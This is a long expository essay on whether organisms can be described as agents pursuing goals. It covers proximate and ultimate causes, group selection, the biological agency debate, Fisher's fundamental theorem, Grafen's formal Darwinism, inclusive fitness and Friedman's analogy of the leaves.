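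Dawkins was right about the definition. Scientists often give ordinary words technical meanings, and physicists who speak of attraction between magnets don't mean affection. But Midgley's worry about human motives was better founded than his reply suggests. In *The Selfish Gene*, Dawkins advised readers to teach generosity because "we are born selfish". That doesn't follow from the selfishness of genes in his sense, as the stinging bee shows. If Dawkins could forget his own careful definition within the same book, his readers probably will too. In the introduction to the 2006 edition, he asked readers to delete the sentence. Veit (2021) adds in *Agential thinking* that Dawkins had come to prefer *The Immortal Gene* as a title, though Dawkins also complained about philosophers who read only a book's title.

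### What moves the animal and why the trait evolved

Biologists distinguish two kinds of cause for what an animal does. The *proximate* cause is whatever makes the animal do it now, such as a hormone, a smell or a memory. The *ultimate* cause is the reason the behaviour evolved. The proximate explanation for a swallow's autumn migration is that shortening days change its hormones, and it becomes restless and flies south. The ultimate explanation is that swallows which stayed in the north found few insects in winter and left fewer descendants. A complete account of the migration needs both explanations.

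"The swallow wants to escape the cold" could be a proximate or an ultimate explanation of migration. It is doubtful as a proximate explanation because swallows set off while the weather is still mild, but it is acceptable shorthand for an ultimate explanation if "wants" refers to what migration is for. Okasha reads talk of what honeybees want in this way.

People who confuse the two kinds of cause find some behaviour baffling. A reed warbler will feed a cuckoo chick several times its own size because the sight of a gaping mouth and the sound of begging prompt it to feed. In most nests, the mouths belong to its own chicks. Feeding the cuckoo makes no sense if we assume the warbler acts from a wish to raise its own offspring.

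The opposite mistake is to reject an ultimate explanation because the animal couldn't have worked it out. The anthropologist Marshall Sahlins objected in 1976 that theories about helping relatives require animals to calculate fractions, which many human languages don't have words for. Dawkins answered that a snail's shell is a logarithmic spiral, although the snail can't do logarithms. Likewise, a worker bee can eat the eggs less closely related to her without knowing that 0.15 is less than 0.25.

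### One body, one purpose

Okasha argues that saying the bee wants something adds to saying that egg-eating has a function, because functions belong to traits, while wants belong to whole organisms. For example, a meerkat's alarm call has a function, but the meerkat "wants" to warn its companions. Calling the whole animal an agent therefore assumes that it has *unity of purpose*, meaning that its traits evolved because they all contributed to a single overall goal, its fitness.

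Okasha compares this with what we expect of people, whose goals should mostly fit together and whose actions should mostly serve those goals. Small lapses don't matter, but if a person's goals conflicted constantly and her actions defeated them, we could no longer say what she was trying to do. He describes three cases in which an animal falls short of the biological equivalent.

The first example is a fruit fly, *Drosophila pseudoobscura*. Males have one X and one Y chromosome, and normally half their sperm carry the X and half carry the Y. Some males have a variant X that destroys the sperm carrying the Y. They produce far fewer working sperm, and all their offspring are daughters. Suppose an ordinary male has 100 offspring, including 50 daughters that inherit his X. A male with the variant might have only 80 offspring, but all 80 inherit the variant, so it spreads even though he has fewer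 offspring. His courtship and feeding still help him reproduce, but his sperm production works against this, so a biologist who assumed that everything in the fly served one end would misunderstand his sperm.

The second is an ant infected with the liver fluke *Dicrocoelium dendriticum*. Each evening the ant climbs a blade of grass, clamps its jaws on the tip and stays there. This makes a sheep more likely to eat the ant, and the fluke needs to get into a sheep to complete its life cycle. Okasha says it is as if the ant were pursuing two incompatible goals. But one could also say that there are two organisms, each with its own unity of purpose, and that the climbing belongs to the fluke. On that reading, it is a mistake to assume that everything an ant's body does must serve the ant.

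The third is imaginary. Suppose a gene in female mice makes a mother kill any of her pups that lack a copy of it. If the mother has one copy and the father has none, about four pups in a litter of eight will inherit it. If she killed none, she might have enough milk for five to survive, and on average 2.5 of those would carry the gene. If she killed the four without it, the other four might all survive.

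| | No killing | Killing |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving pups | 5 | 4 |
| Survivors with the killing gene | 2.5 | 4 |
| Survivors with a given variant on another chromosome (mother has one copy) | 2.5 | 2 |

The gene spreads, although the mother ends up with fewer surviving young. What she "wants" can't explain this, because the killing defeats the goal that biologists would attribute to her. As the last row shows, the arrangement would be unstable because selection would favour variants elsewhere in her genome that stopped the killing. Okasha remarks that the case is less far-fetched than it sounds. Some flour beetles carry a gene called *Medea*, which kills a mother's offspring that don't inherit it, though it acts in the egg and not through her behaviour.

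Okasha treats the mouse as a case of an action that defeats a goal, and the fly as a case of conflicting goals. The difference seems slight, since in both cases a gene spreads at the expense of the rest of the genome. This doesn't undermine his main point, that such conflicts are fairly rare because organisms have evolved ways of suppressing them. An animal's two copies of a gene usually have an equal chance of getting into a sperm or egg, so a gene normally spreads only if it helps the animal or its relatives to reproduce.

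"The organism pursues its fitness" therefore adds to a list of functions the claim that they fit together, which is usually true but could have been false. This doesn't mean that the organism literally wants anything, and Okasha doesn't say that it does. One could state the same fact without mentioning agents, by saying that an animal's genes mostly get into the next generation by the same route.

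### What a group would want

Groups of animals have much less unity of purpose than single animals, and biologists who overlooked this made a well-known mistake. In 1962 the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards proposed that many animals limit their own breeding so that their group doesn't exhaust its food. If a flock had aims, this would be a sensible one. But critics pointed out at the time that he had neglected how selection acts on the individuals in the group. *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization* (Bourrat and Barron, 2026) uses the episode to illustrate the risks of explaining things by goals.

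Suppose 99 pairs in a colony of 100 show restraint and raise two chicks each, while one unrestrained pair raises three, and the chicks inherit their parents' tendency. The ratio of unrestrained to restrained birds grows by half each generation, so unrestrained birds are a majority after 12 generations. When the food runs out, both kinds starve alike. Restraint could still spread if unrestrained colonies died out fast enough and restrained ones replaced them, but few biologists thought this happened often.

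Michael Wade's *Group Selection among Laboratory Populations of Tribolium* (1976) reports experiments that directly tested selection between groups of *Tribolium castaneum*, a beetle that lives in flour. Wade started each population with 16 adults, kept 48 populations in each treatment, and counted the adults after 37 days. In one treatment he founded the next set of populations with beetles from the most crowded populations, and in another with beetles from the least crowded. In a control treatment, each population supplied the founders of exactly one successor, so selection could act only within populations.

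The treatments diverged within three or four rounds, and at times the selected populations differed from the controls by more than 200 per cent. Selection between groups can therefore work, at least when an experimenter imposes it this strictly. But Wade's selection for small populations favoured beetles that ate more eggs and young, so these populations did not simply evolve restraint. Cannibalism explained only part of the differences in numbers, because egg-laying, body weight and the time beetles took to mature had also changed.

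Wade's procedure selected for low counts, however the beetles produced them. Cannibalism lowers the count and may also benefit the cannibal, which gets a meal and removes a competitor. Someone who asked what a group would do to keep its numbers down would probably think of smaller families rather than cannibalism. Even in the controls, where nobody was selecting for small populations, numbers fell from over 200 adults to about 50 in nine rounds. Selection within each population favoured beetles whose success left the population smaller.

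### Godfrey-Smith's warning

In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), Peter Godfrey-Smith calls the agent view of evolution "something of a trap". He accepts that it can help biologists find hypotheses, but complains, in a passage Veit quotes, that people who start thinking about little agents with agendas find it hard to stop. Humans are good at thinking about rivals and plots, so an agenda feels like an explanation even when it isn't one, and someone who finds one agenda unsatisfactory tends to look for another.

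He also argues that an agent pursuing a goal over a million years has to exist for a million years. Organisms don't last that long, so anyone who describes evolution as the pursuit of a goal has to find something that does. The obvious candidate is the gene, which persists as copies. But natural selection doesn't require anything to persist. It would still operate if offspring merely resembled their parents and inherited no part of them intact. The agent view can therefore make persistence look like a requirement of evolution when only the metaphor requires it.

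The philosopher Daniel Dennett admired the book but disagreed with the warning. He wrote that he had expected "a parade of Bad Examples" and found none. He held that treating something as if it had beliefs and desires is a useful way to predict what it will do, and that it is a mistake to draw a strict line between real and metaphorical agents.

Veit tries to supply the missing examples. In one, *Pseudomonas fluorescens* bacteria live in a beaker of broth. Mutants that make glue form a mat at the surface, where there is more oxygen. Other mutants then arise in the mat that get the oxygen without making glue. Biologists call them cheats, and when there are too many the mat collapses. In experiments that Katrin Hammerschmidt and colleagues published in 2014, groups whose life cycle made use of the cheats evolved higher fitness than groups whose life cycle purged them, though one would expect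 a group to do best by getting rid of its cheats. The cheats could leave a failing mat and, rather like seeds, start new ones.

Veit thinks that the word "cheat" made this possibility harder to see, and the biologist Corina Tarnita has proposed the neutral terms "producers" and "non-producers". Those terms seem sensible, but the example is weak evidence against talk of agents in general, because the researchers did think of the hypothesis and nobody knows whether they would have thought of it sooner with other words. Veit also allows that the mistake may have been to pick the wrong kind of agent. Wynne-Edwards's self-denying birds support Godfrey-Smith's case better, because an imagined aim led biologists to expect behaviour that selection would usually eliminate.

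### Whether organisms really are agents

Everyone in that dispute could agree that talk of agents is at least partly a metaphor. But since about 2015 a group of biologists and philosophers has argued that organisms are literally agents. The philosopher Denis Walsh thinks the modern synthesis, the mid-twentieth-century combination of Darwin's theory with genetics, left organisms out. In the Big Biology podcast episode *A retrospective on agency* (2023), he describes it as a very powerful theory of abstract populations of genotypes, each with its own growth rate.

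In 2022 Walsh and the biologists Sonia Sultan and Armin Moczek defined agency as a living system's capacity to take part in its own persistence, maintenance and function by regulating itself in response to the conditions it meets. They said that this involves no consciousness or intention. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026), they think agency can fill gaps left by gene-focused explanations, such as how new traits originate. *Forces, friction and fractionation*, a review of Walsh's book, calls his picture intuitive and says that organisms seem to "robustly achieve desired ends", though words like "desired" worry his critics.

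The most detailed criticism is *Biological agency* (DiFrisco and Gawne, 2025), which argues that there are only two kinds of goal-directedness. One is adaptation, which natural selection explains. The other comes from mental representations, which only some animals have. On this view, yeast, ferns and mammals share nothing beyond adaptation that needs a further concept.

They give the example of wound healing. Saying that a wound heals because the organism is an agent with the goal of healing doesn't predict failures of healing, such as those in some tumours, and experimenters can't remove the agency to see what happens. Biologists explain healing by signals between cells, and they use natural selection to explain why those signals are at useful levels.

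DiFrisco and Gawne also ask how anyone could tell what an organism's goals are without referring to selection. Male antechinuses, small Australian marsupials, mate so frantically that they develop ulcers and anaemia and soon die, while males that researchers keep away from females live longer. Observers can't tell whether this is self-destruction or success without counting the males' offspring. Nor can a goal be defined as whatever state an organism reliably reaches, because death would then count as a goal.

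Finally, they find it hard to understand what it means for an organism to take part in its own development. A patient can take part in her treatment or leave it to the doctors, because the treatment is separate from her. An embryo's development is not separate from the embryo, so it is unclear what it would mean for the embryo not to take part.

The biologist Jerry Coyne endorsed the criticism in January 2025 on his blog, Why Evolution Is True. His example is a cat that grows thicker fur in winter. He says selection favoured genes that make the body respond to cold, so there is no need to bring in purpose. He also objects that the John Templeton Foundation, which he accuses of wanting science to support religion, has spent millions of dollars on research into agency, including one grant of $14.5 million. The funding may explain why there is so much of this research, but it is irrelevant to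 whether the research is right.

Sultan replied in Quanta Magazine that the critics had misunderstood the proposal. She said that agency is the physical outcome of natural processes and that its widespread existence is a testable hypothesis. The science writer Philip Ball, who had surveyed the field for the John Templeton Foundation (2023), wrote a longer reply, *A response to ‘Biological agency’*. He accuses DiFrisco and Gawne of a category error. He regards agency as a phenomenon that mechanisms and selection produce, not as an alternative to them. He points out that hunger is an adaptation too, but that we can't infer from this how the brain produces hunger or what a hungry animal will do.

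This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that selection explains everything about behaviour, but DiFrisco and Gawne don't hold that view, and physiologists already study hunger without the word "agency". Ball also compares agency to photosynthesis, a word that covers many molecular events and that nobody wants to drop. The comparison works only if agency, like photosynthesis, is one kind of process, and the critics doubt that it is.

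One of Ball's own examples shows how such language can mislead. He says that a phage's pursuit of bacteria is just as goal-directed as a fox's pursuit of a hare. But phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, can't swim. They drift by diffusion until they bump into a bacterium, so they aren't pursuing anything.

Defenders of agency have a stronger case where an animal's behaviour changes the course of evolution. If some members of a species start eating a new plant, selection may begin to favour teeth or enzymes that suit it, even though no gene caused them to try it. But biologists have studied such effects since the nineteenth century, so the question is again what the word "agency" adds. Okasha told Quanta Magazine that it often seems to be a fancy synonym for plasticity, the ability to respond differently in different conditions. Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, accepts that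 defenders must show where agency fits among causes and that some explanations need it. In 2026 the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell, who thinks all organisms act for reasons of their own, still said that the field needs a proper theory of agency. His colleague Henry Potter thinks the first step is to find ways to measure it.

Bourrat and Barron take a middle position by separating two questions. The first is whether something could have a goal at all. To test this, they imagine moving it to a random place in its normal environment and ask whether it could keep itself going and reproduce. Most organisms pass, and so do many single cells and whole bee colonies. A heart fails because a surgeon would have to connect it in exactly the right way. An ordinary gene fails too, but some retrotransposons pass. Retrotransposons are stretches of DNA that encode the enzymes for copying themselves to new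 places in the genome.

The second question is whether it is useful to explain something by a goal. It can be, even for things that fail the test. "The heart is for pumping blood" is a good short explanation, and treating a gene as if it were trying to multiply can suggest hypotheses. But such explanations can also mislead. Biologists once thought that worker bees existed to serve their queen, which obscured how much the workers control her.

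Bourrat and Barron admit that their test depends on which environment one chooses. A worker honeybee alone in a field will soon die, but she will do well almost anywhere in her own hive. Even there she reproduces poorly, because other workers eat most of the eggs she lays.

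## Whether natural selection maximises fitness

Several ecology textbooks assume that natural selection maximises fitness. Most population geneticists, who study how gene frequencies change, doubt that anyone can justify this as a general rule. Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, separates four claims that people confuse. They differ in whether fitness means the population's average or an individual's, and in whether selection reaches equilibrium where that fitness is highest or only tends to increase it. All four concern only the result of selection, so they can be tested mathematically, and none requires anything to aim at fitness or compare options.

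### A population that climbs and one that sinks

Suppose 200 microbes reproduce by copying themselves. A hundred have a fitness of 1.2, meaning that they leave 1.2 offspring each on average, and the other hundred have a fitness of 1.0, so mean fitness is 1.1. The two types leave 120 and 100 offspring. The fitter type now makes up about 54.5 per cent of the population, and mean fitness has risen to about 1.109.

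The rise equals the *variance* in fitness divided by the mean fitness. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Both types are 0.1 away from the mean, so the variance is 0.01 and the rise is 0.01 divided by 1.1. The formula works for any number of types. Each type's new share is its old share times its fitness, divided by the old mean, so the new mean is the average of the squared fitnesses divided by the old mean. Subtracting the old mean leaves the variance divided by the old mean.

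A variance can't be negative, so the mean can't fall. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) includes a proof that, without mutation, the mean rises until only the fittest of the original types is left. In the example, the fitter microbes make up 99 per cent of the population after 25 generations. Selection maximises mean fitness here, but only among the types present at the start. If a fitness of 1.5 is possible but no microbe starts with it, the population will never reach it.

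All this depends on each type's fitness staying the same. Suppose instead that some microbes, the cooperators, release an enzyme that digests food for the whole population, while others, the defectors, eat the food but make no enzyme. If *p* is the share of cooperators, a cooperator has a fitness of 3*p* and a defector 1 + 3*p*.

| Generation | Cooperators | Cooperator's fitness | Defector's fitness | Mean fitness |
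|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 2.70 | 3.70 | 2.80 |
| 1 | 87% | 2.60 | 3.60 | 2.74 |
| 5 | 62% | 1.85 | 2.85 | 2.23 |
| 10 | 4% | 0.12 | 1.12 | 1.08 |

A defector always leaves one more offspring than a cooperator, so defectors spread. As they spread, there is less enzyme, and both types do worse. Mean fitness is 1 + 2*p*, where *p* is the fraction of cooperators, so it falls to its minimum of 1 as cooperators disappear. Selection therefore minimises mean fitness in this population, without any mutation, accidents or bad weather.

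### Fisher's fundamental theorem

In 1930 the statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher published what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. According to the theorem, the rate of increase in fitness at any time equals the genetic variance in fitness at that time. Fisher compared it to the second law of thermodynamics, and many readers took it to mean that a population's mean fitness can never fall. The geneticist Sewall Wright, who pictured populations climbing hills in a landscape of mean fitness, thought the theorem supported his picture.

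The cooperators show that the theorem is false on that reading. Fisher knew of such cases, since he published an example of falling mean fitness in 1941. That same year he emphatically denied ever having written about the evolution of mean fitness, according to *Causal attribution by the chain rule* (Frank, 2026).

In 1972 George Price proposed a reading on which Fisher's theorem is true, and Warren Ewens brought it to the attention of other population geneticists in 1989. On this reading, the theorem covers only the part of the change in mean fitness that comes from changes in the shares of the types, with the fitness of each type held fixed. For the cooperators, with the fitnesses held at 2.7 and 3.7, one generation's change in shares would raise the mean by 0.032, from 2.8 to 2.832. This rise equals the variance, 0.09, divided by the original mean. But both fitnesses also drop by 0.096,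 so the mean falls by 0.064 overall.

Frank shows that this split is ordinary algebra. If a quantity is the product of *b* and *x*, its change is *b* times the change in *x*, plus the new *x* times the change in *b*. Here *x* stands for the shares and *b* for the fitnesses.

The calculation needs one more step for sexual organisms, because their offspring aren't copies of a parent. Fisher gave each gene variant an *average effect*, roughly the average change in fitness if a randomly chosen individual had one more copy of it. Adding up the average effects of an individual's gene variants gives its predicted fitness, and the variance of these predictions is the *additive genetic variance*. The partial change in mean fitness is the additive genetic variance divided by mean fitness. *Cumulants, Moments and Selection* (2025) explains that Fisher's own version has no division because he measured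 fitness as a continuous growth rate rather than as offspring per generation.

### Whether the partial change is what selection does

Everyone now accepts the algebra, but people still dispute whether the partial change is the part of the total change that natural selection *causes*. If it is, selection always pushes mean fitness upwards, even when mean fitness falls overall.

Frank explains Fisher's view by comparing selection to gravity. A physicist can isolate the pull of gravity on a body from friction and everything else that affects its path. Birch and Ewens reject this way of isolating selection, and the example of the cooperators suggests they are right. When a balloon rises, gravity still pulls it down, but a separate force, the pressure of the surrounding air, pushes it up. Among the microbes, however, fitness fell only because selection left fewer cooperators, so it makes little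 sense to attribute the gain of 0.032 to selection and the loss of 0.096 to the environment.

Okasha suggested in 2008 that the partial change is the change selection would cause in a constant environment, if the environment includes the frequencies of all the other genes. Birch replies that where those frequencies affect fitness, selection can never act in a constant environment, because it changes the frequencies. He prefers Ewens's more modest reading, in which the partial change is the part one can calculate without knowing who mates with whom.

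Grafen (2020), in *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection*, defends the theorem. He thinks Fisher wanted to give an exact form to Darwin's idea that selection is an improving process, which requires separating selection's contribution from other causes of change, and he complains that the critics have offered no alternative. *The purpose of adaptation* goes further and treats the theorem as a formal foundation for the view that organisms will seem to have the purpose of maximising their fitness. The theorem can't support that view, because it covers only part of the change in a population's average fitness and doesn't show whether any individual has the best available traits.

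*The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (2021) proves that variance in fitness determines how fast the make-up of a population changes. This holds for the cooperators too. A population whose members vary in fitness will therefore change, but it will not necessarily improve.

Fisher didn't expect mean fitness to keep rising. A population that grew by just 1 per cent per generation would be about 21,000 times larger after a thousand generations. According to *Wright's adaptive landscape versus Fisher's fundamental theorem* (2011), he inferred that something must usually cancel the gains from selection. He called this the deterioration of the environment, and thought most of it would come from competitors that were also improving.

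Ten pages after the theorem, Fisher gave an equation for the total change:

d*M*/d*t* = *W* − *D* − *M*/*C*

*M* is mean fitness, measured as the birth rate minus the death rate. *W* is the gain from selection, *D* is the deterioration of the environment, and *M*/*C* is the effect of crowding, with *C* a constant. If *W* equals *D*, mean fitness settles at zero even though selection continues.

Grafen worked out a more detailed version in which the best value of a trait keeps changing. Suppose that the best date for a bird to lay its eggs gets earlier by the same amount every year. Selection eventually moves the average laying date earlier at the same rate, but the average always stays some days behind the best date. The lag is longer if the best date shifts faster or selection is weaker, and shorter if mutation supplies more variation.

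### Genes in combination

Sex also complicates the claim that selection maximises fitness, even when nobody's fitness depends on what others do. The standard example is sickle-cell anaemia. Where malaria is common, people with one copy of the sickle-cell variant are better protected than people with none, while people with two copies have the disease. If fitness is 1 with one copy, 0.9 with none and 0 with two, and people mate at random, the variant settles at one in eleven of all copies of the gene. Mean fitness is then 0.909, the highest that any frequency of the variant can produce.

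So the population maximises its mean fitness, but only about one in six people has the fittest combination, and just under one in a hundred has the disease. Selection can't keep everyone at one copy. If everyone had one copy, a quarter of their children would have none and a quarter would have two, so mean fitness would drop from 1 to 0.725 in a generation.

Mathematicians proved in 1959 that with one gene, constant fitnesses and random mating, mean fitness rises and settles at a peak. With two genes, mean fitness can fall. Suppose an organism carries one copy of each of two genes, and that they work well only in matching pairs, so *AB* and *ab* have a fitness of 1.2 while *Ab* and *aB* have a fitness of 1.0. Half the population is *AB* and half is *ab*. If they mate at random and the genes are on different chromosomes, a quarter of the offspring get a mismatched pair, and mean fitness falls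 from 1.2 to 1.15.

In 1964 the statistician P. A. P. Moran constructed a two-gene model in which a population under selection moves to lower mean fitness and settles far from any fitness peak. In a generation where all the parents are equally fit, selection has no effect, and the fall comes from *recombination*, the reshuffling of genes in sexual reproduction. Birch explains that a variant spreads if its present carriers do well, whatever combinations of genes their offspring will inherit.

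### Individuals that do their best

Ecologists could accept all of this and say that they never meant the population's average fitness. They usually ask whether an individual has the best traits available to it, given what other individuals are doing.

Once every microbe defects, each has a fitness of 1, and a lone cooperator would have almost 0. Each defector is therefore doing as well as it can against the others, a situation game theorists call a *Nash equilibrium*, but mean fitness is at its lowest. When every microbe cooperates, mean fitness is 3, the highest possible, but none is doing as well as it can, because a lone defector would have a fitness of about 4. *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links* (Okasha and Paternotte, 2014) concludes from games of this kind, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, that maximising by individuals and maximising by populations are independent.

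Elephant seals are a real example of this difference. A few males father most of the pups and most males father none, so a colony could grow faster if it produced far fewer males. Yet about half the pups are male. The usual explanation, given in Fisher's 1930 book, is that every pup has one father and one mother. If 100 females and 20 males produce 100 pups, a female has one pup on average and a male has five, so mothers of sons get more grandchildren on average. This advantage disappears only when the sexes are equally common. A mother then can't get more grandchildren by having more sons or more daughters, even though the colony would grow faster with fewer males.

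Selection doesn't always bring individuals to even a local peak of fitness. Birds might evolve medium-sized beaks because medium-sized seeds are the most plentiful. Once nearly all the birds have such beaks, those seeds run short, and a bird with a slightly larger or smaller beak does better. In some models, selection takes a population to a point where every nearby alternative is fitter, and the population then splits in two.

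### Grafen's formal Darwinism

Since 1999 Grafen has tried to give the ecologists' assumption a mathematical basis, in a project he calls formal Darwinism. He wants to connect changes in gene frequencies with organisms that act *as if* they were trying to maximise their fitness.

He describes the gene frequencies with Price's equation. Each individual has a fitness *w* and a number *p* for how much of some gene variant it carries. The average of *p* changes by the covariance of *w* and *p*, divided by mean fitness. Covariance measures how far two quantities go up and down together. In the first population of microbes, *p* is 1 for the fitter type and 0 for the other. The covariance is 0.05, and dividing it by the mean fitness of 1.1 gives about 0.045, which is how much the fitter type's share rose.

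Grafen describes the organism with a tool from economics, which consists of a set of possible options and a quantity to maximise. As *Evolutionarily stable preferences* points out, economists don't take such maximising literally even for people. Grafen then proves four links between the two descriptions. For a population of birds whose beaks affect their fitness, they are roughly these:

1. If every bird has the best possible beak, there is nothing for selection to act on, and no other possible beak would spread.
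2. If every bird has the same inferior beak, there is nothing for selection to act on yet, but a better beak would spread if it appeared.
3. If the birds' beaks differ in how much fitness they give, selection has something to act on, and each gene's frequency changes according to its covariance with fitness.
4. If there is nothing for selection to act on and no other possible beak would spread, every bird has the best possible beak.

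The proofs assume that there is no mutation, that a parent is equally likely to pass on either of its copies of a gene, and that all individuals face the same problem. Grafen's first version in 2002 also excluded social behaviour and any effect of a trait's frequency on fitness. His 2006 version allows social behaviour if inclusive fitness replaces fitness as the quantity to maximise.

Okasha and Paternotte object that Grafen's links don't support ecologists' assumption that selection, left to itself, produces well-designed organisms. The links would still hold if genetic obstacles constantly prevented this. In the sickle-cell case, for instance, gene frequencies stop changing although most people don't have the fittest combination. Grafen's third link holds even here because he counts selection as having something to act on if any *conceivable* gene would change in frequency, even one that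 nobody carries. Okasha and Paternotte grant that ecologists may be right that such cases are rare, but the evidence for this would be the success of ecologists' research, not Grafen's proofs.

Birch makes the related objection that Grafen's conditions don't identify the points where populations settle. Ecologists want to know what organisms are like at those points. The sickle-cell population has settled but doesn't meet the conditions. A population in which everyone had exactly one copy of the sickle-cell gene would meet them for only one generation, because some of the children would inherit two copies or none.

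The links also don't show that selection moves organisms *towards* the best traits. Male side-blotched lizards have orange, blue or yellow throats. Orange males take mates from blue ones, blue males guard their mates against yellow ones, and yellow males sneak past orange ones to mate. Each colour becomes common and then declines as the colour that beats it spreads. At every step the genes that go with higher fitness spread, as in Grafen's third link, but the lizards never get closer to a best colour.

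The biologist Peter Hammerstein is more hopeful. He compares evolution to a streetcar that makes several temporary stops before its final one. The sickle-cell balance would be a temporary stop, because a mutation that protected against malaria without causing anaemia would spread. But Grafen can't use this defence, since his proofs exclude mutation. Real populations also reach the final stop only if the right mutations turn up before the environment changes, and we can't predict from theory whether they will.

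Levin and Grafen (2019), in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, accept that nobody has a fully general proof and defend the idea as a practical framework. Birch's conclusion is close to this. He thinks biologists should stop looking for a law that always holds and ask under what conditions selection produces the best available trait. If an animal's trait is close to the best, they can infer that its ancestors probably met those conditions.

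### How to count relatives

If individuals generally maximise anything, it is most likely inclusive fitness. The biologist William Hamilton introduced this concept in 1964, along with a rule for when selection favours helping a relative. Helping spreads when *rb* is greater than *c*, where *c* is how many fewer offspring the helper has, *b* is how many more the relative has, and *r* is their relatedness. Between full siblings, *r* is one half.

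Hamilton's definition of inclusive fitness leaves out the offspring an animal has only because others helped it. Fromhage and Jennions argued in *The Strategic Reference Gene* (2018) that this leaves out too much, and proposed "folk inclusive fitness", which counts all of an animal's own offspring plus its weighted effects on relatives. Their main example since then has been the termite queen, who can't reproduce without her workers. Leaving out the offspring she has because of their help would seem to give her an inclusive fitness of zero.

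Wild and West (November 2026) defended Hamilton's version in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*. They say it leaves out only the help that differs from the population's average. If a queen and a worker swapped roles in a colony that rears *f* offspring, the queen would lose *f* offspring of her own and gain half as much through her relative, so she is better off as queen, as one would expect.

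They also argue that the folk version counts some offspring twice. Suppose a rare gene makes an animal give up three offspring so that its full siblings have four more between them. Half of its siblings also carry the gene, so their help gives it two extra offspring on average. A carrier therefore has one fewer offspring than a non-carrier, and the gene declines. Hamilton's rule gives the same result, since half of four is less than three. The folk version starts with the carrier's net loss of one and adds half of its siblings' four extra offspring. This gives a gain of one, which wrongly implies that the gene spreads.

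Fromhage and Jennions had seen this problem, and they propose asking what difference it makes if only one animal changes its behaviour. The two offspring it gets from its siblings' help are then not counted, because it would have had them anyway, and the result is again a loss of one. Wild and West reply that this comparison only undoes the error of counting those offspring in the first place. The corrected folk version and Hamilton's agree in this example, so the dispute seems to be partly about how to count offspring.

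But Wild and West also give two conditions a quantity must meet for organisms to maximise it. The organism must control it, and selection must favour genes that increase it. Uncorrected folk inclusive fitness fails the first condition because it counts the effects of help from others, which an animal doesn't control. Both sides could agree that maximising here means having the best of the traits possible at a given time. Fromhage and Jennions explicitly deny that their quantity rises over the generations.

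### When individuals maximise inclusive fitness

Lehmann, Alger and Weibull (2015), in *Does evolution lead to maximizing behavior?*, tried to determine exactly when selection makes individuals act as if they were maximising something. In their model, asexual animals live in a very large number of small groups. Some offspring stay in their group and others move to a random one. The model allows any kind of interaction between adults, and their payoffs affect how many offspring they have.

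Lehmann and colleagues asked whether *uninvadable* behaviour, which no rare mutant can displace, is also what individuals would choose if each were maximising some goal of its own. They tried two versions of inclusive fitness as the goal, and neither led individuals to choose uninvadable behaviour in every case.

Relatedness is partly a result of selection. Suppose a mutant gene makes animals help their neighbours much more, so many more offspring survive nearby. Later carriers will then live among more relatives than they otherwise would, which changes how much their neighbours' offspring should count. The right weights therefore depend on the gene's effects over many generations, which no individual controls.

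The problem disappears if selection is weak, so that the mutant barely affects who lives near whom. Individuals then act as if they were maximising a mixture of their own payoff, the payoff they would get if their neighbours behaved as they do, and their advantage over their neighbours. The last matters because neighbours' offspring compete for the same places. With two adults per group, one death at a time and a third of the offspring leaving the group, the paper's formulas give these three components weights in the ratio 5:5:2. If all the offspring leave, only an individual's own payoff counts.

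Lehmann and Rousset (2020), in *When Do Individuals Maximize Their Inclusive Fitness?*, extended the analysis to populations with different classes of individual, such as queens and workers. They found that individuals appear to maximise their inclusive fitness if selection is weak and the population is close to an uninvadable state. Even then, each individual maximises it only in the sense of responding best to what the others do. They also think Grafen's 2006 proof doesn't cover social behaviour in any broad sense, because it assumes that the effect of one animal's action doesn't depend on what others do.

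*Social goods dilemmas in heterogeneous societies* (2019) similarly finds that an individual's inclusive fitness is well defined only if selection is weak, effects add up, and further assumptions hold. *What's wrong with evolutionary biology?* reports that some critics, including Martin Nowak and Benjamin Allen, go further and want to abandon inclusive fitness because one can always describe the change in gene frequencies without it. That is true, but a biologist couldn't learn from such a description what an animal's behaviour is good for. Lehmann and Rousset point out that Newton's mechanics is also only an approximation, yet it was good enough to land people on the moon. The comparison is reasonable as long as selection on the trait is weak.

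When selection is strong, Lehmann and colleagues still find that *invasion fitness*, a property of genes rather than organisms, is maximised. It is the rate at which a gene variant multiplies while rare, averaged over all its carriers. In an uninvadable population, no possible variant has a higher invasion fitness than the one already there. A population made up entirely of defectors is uninvadable because a rare cooperator leaves almost no offspring. The variant for defecting therefore has the highest possible invasion fitness, even though mean fitness has fallen from 2.8 to 1.

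This is the most general of the positive results, but it applies only to a population already in such a state. The lizard population keeps cycling instead of settling into one. Okasha and Paternotte add that even where an uninvadable state exists, selection doesn't always lead to it.

Some indirect evidence suggests that real populations get close to an uninvadable state. In 2014 the biologist Andrew Bourke reviewed studies that had measured *rb* − *c* for social behaviour in the wild, and found only a weak tendency for it to be positive. Lehmann and Rousset read this as support for Hamilton's rule, though it could also be read as poor support. Near an uninvadable state, a little more or less helping should make almost no difference to inclusive fitness, so they would expect values near zero. Behaviour that never mattered much to fitness would also produce such values.

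## Plants as a test case

Ecologists who assume that an organism has the best traits available to it often predict its behaviour well, even though nobody can prove that selection generally maximises anything. In 1953 the economist Milton Friedman defended predictions of this kind, using the leaves on a tree as one example.

### Friedman's leaves

Friedman proposed that leaves are placed as if each one deliberately sought as much sunlight as it could get given its neighbours' positions, knew the relevant physics, and could move at once to any free spot. The hypothesis predicts that leaves will usually be denser on the south side of a tree, but that the difference will shrink or disappear if the tree stands on a northern slope or something shades its south side. Leaves don't deliberate and can't move about, but Friedman did not count this against the hypothesis, because he claimed only that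 their density is the same as if they did.

He treated people and firms in the same way. An expert billiard player makes his shots as if he had worked out the angles from formulas, and firms behave as if they were maximising their expected returns. Firms that happen to do what a maximiser would do prosper, whatever their owners are thinking, and the others tend to fail. As with natural selection, this shows at most that the survivors did better than the rivals they faced.

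For Friedman, saying that leaves seek the light was a short way of stating a long list of rules about slopes, shade and neighbours. He wasn't claiming that leaves have goals. The likely explanation, which he gave himself, is that sunlight helps leaves to grow, so more of them grow or survive where there is more sun.

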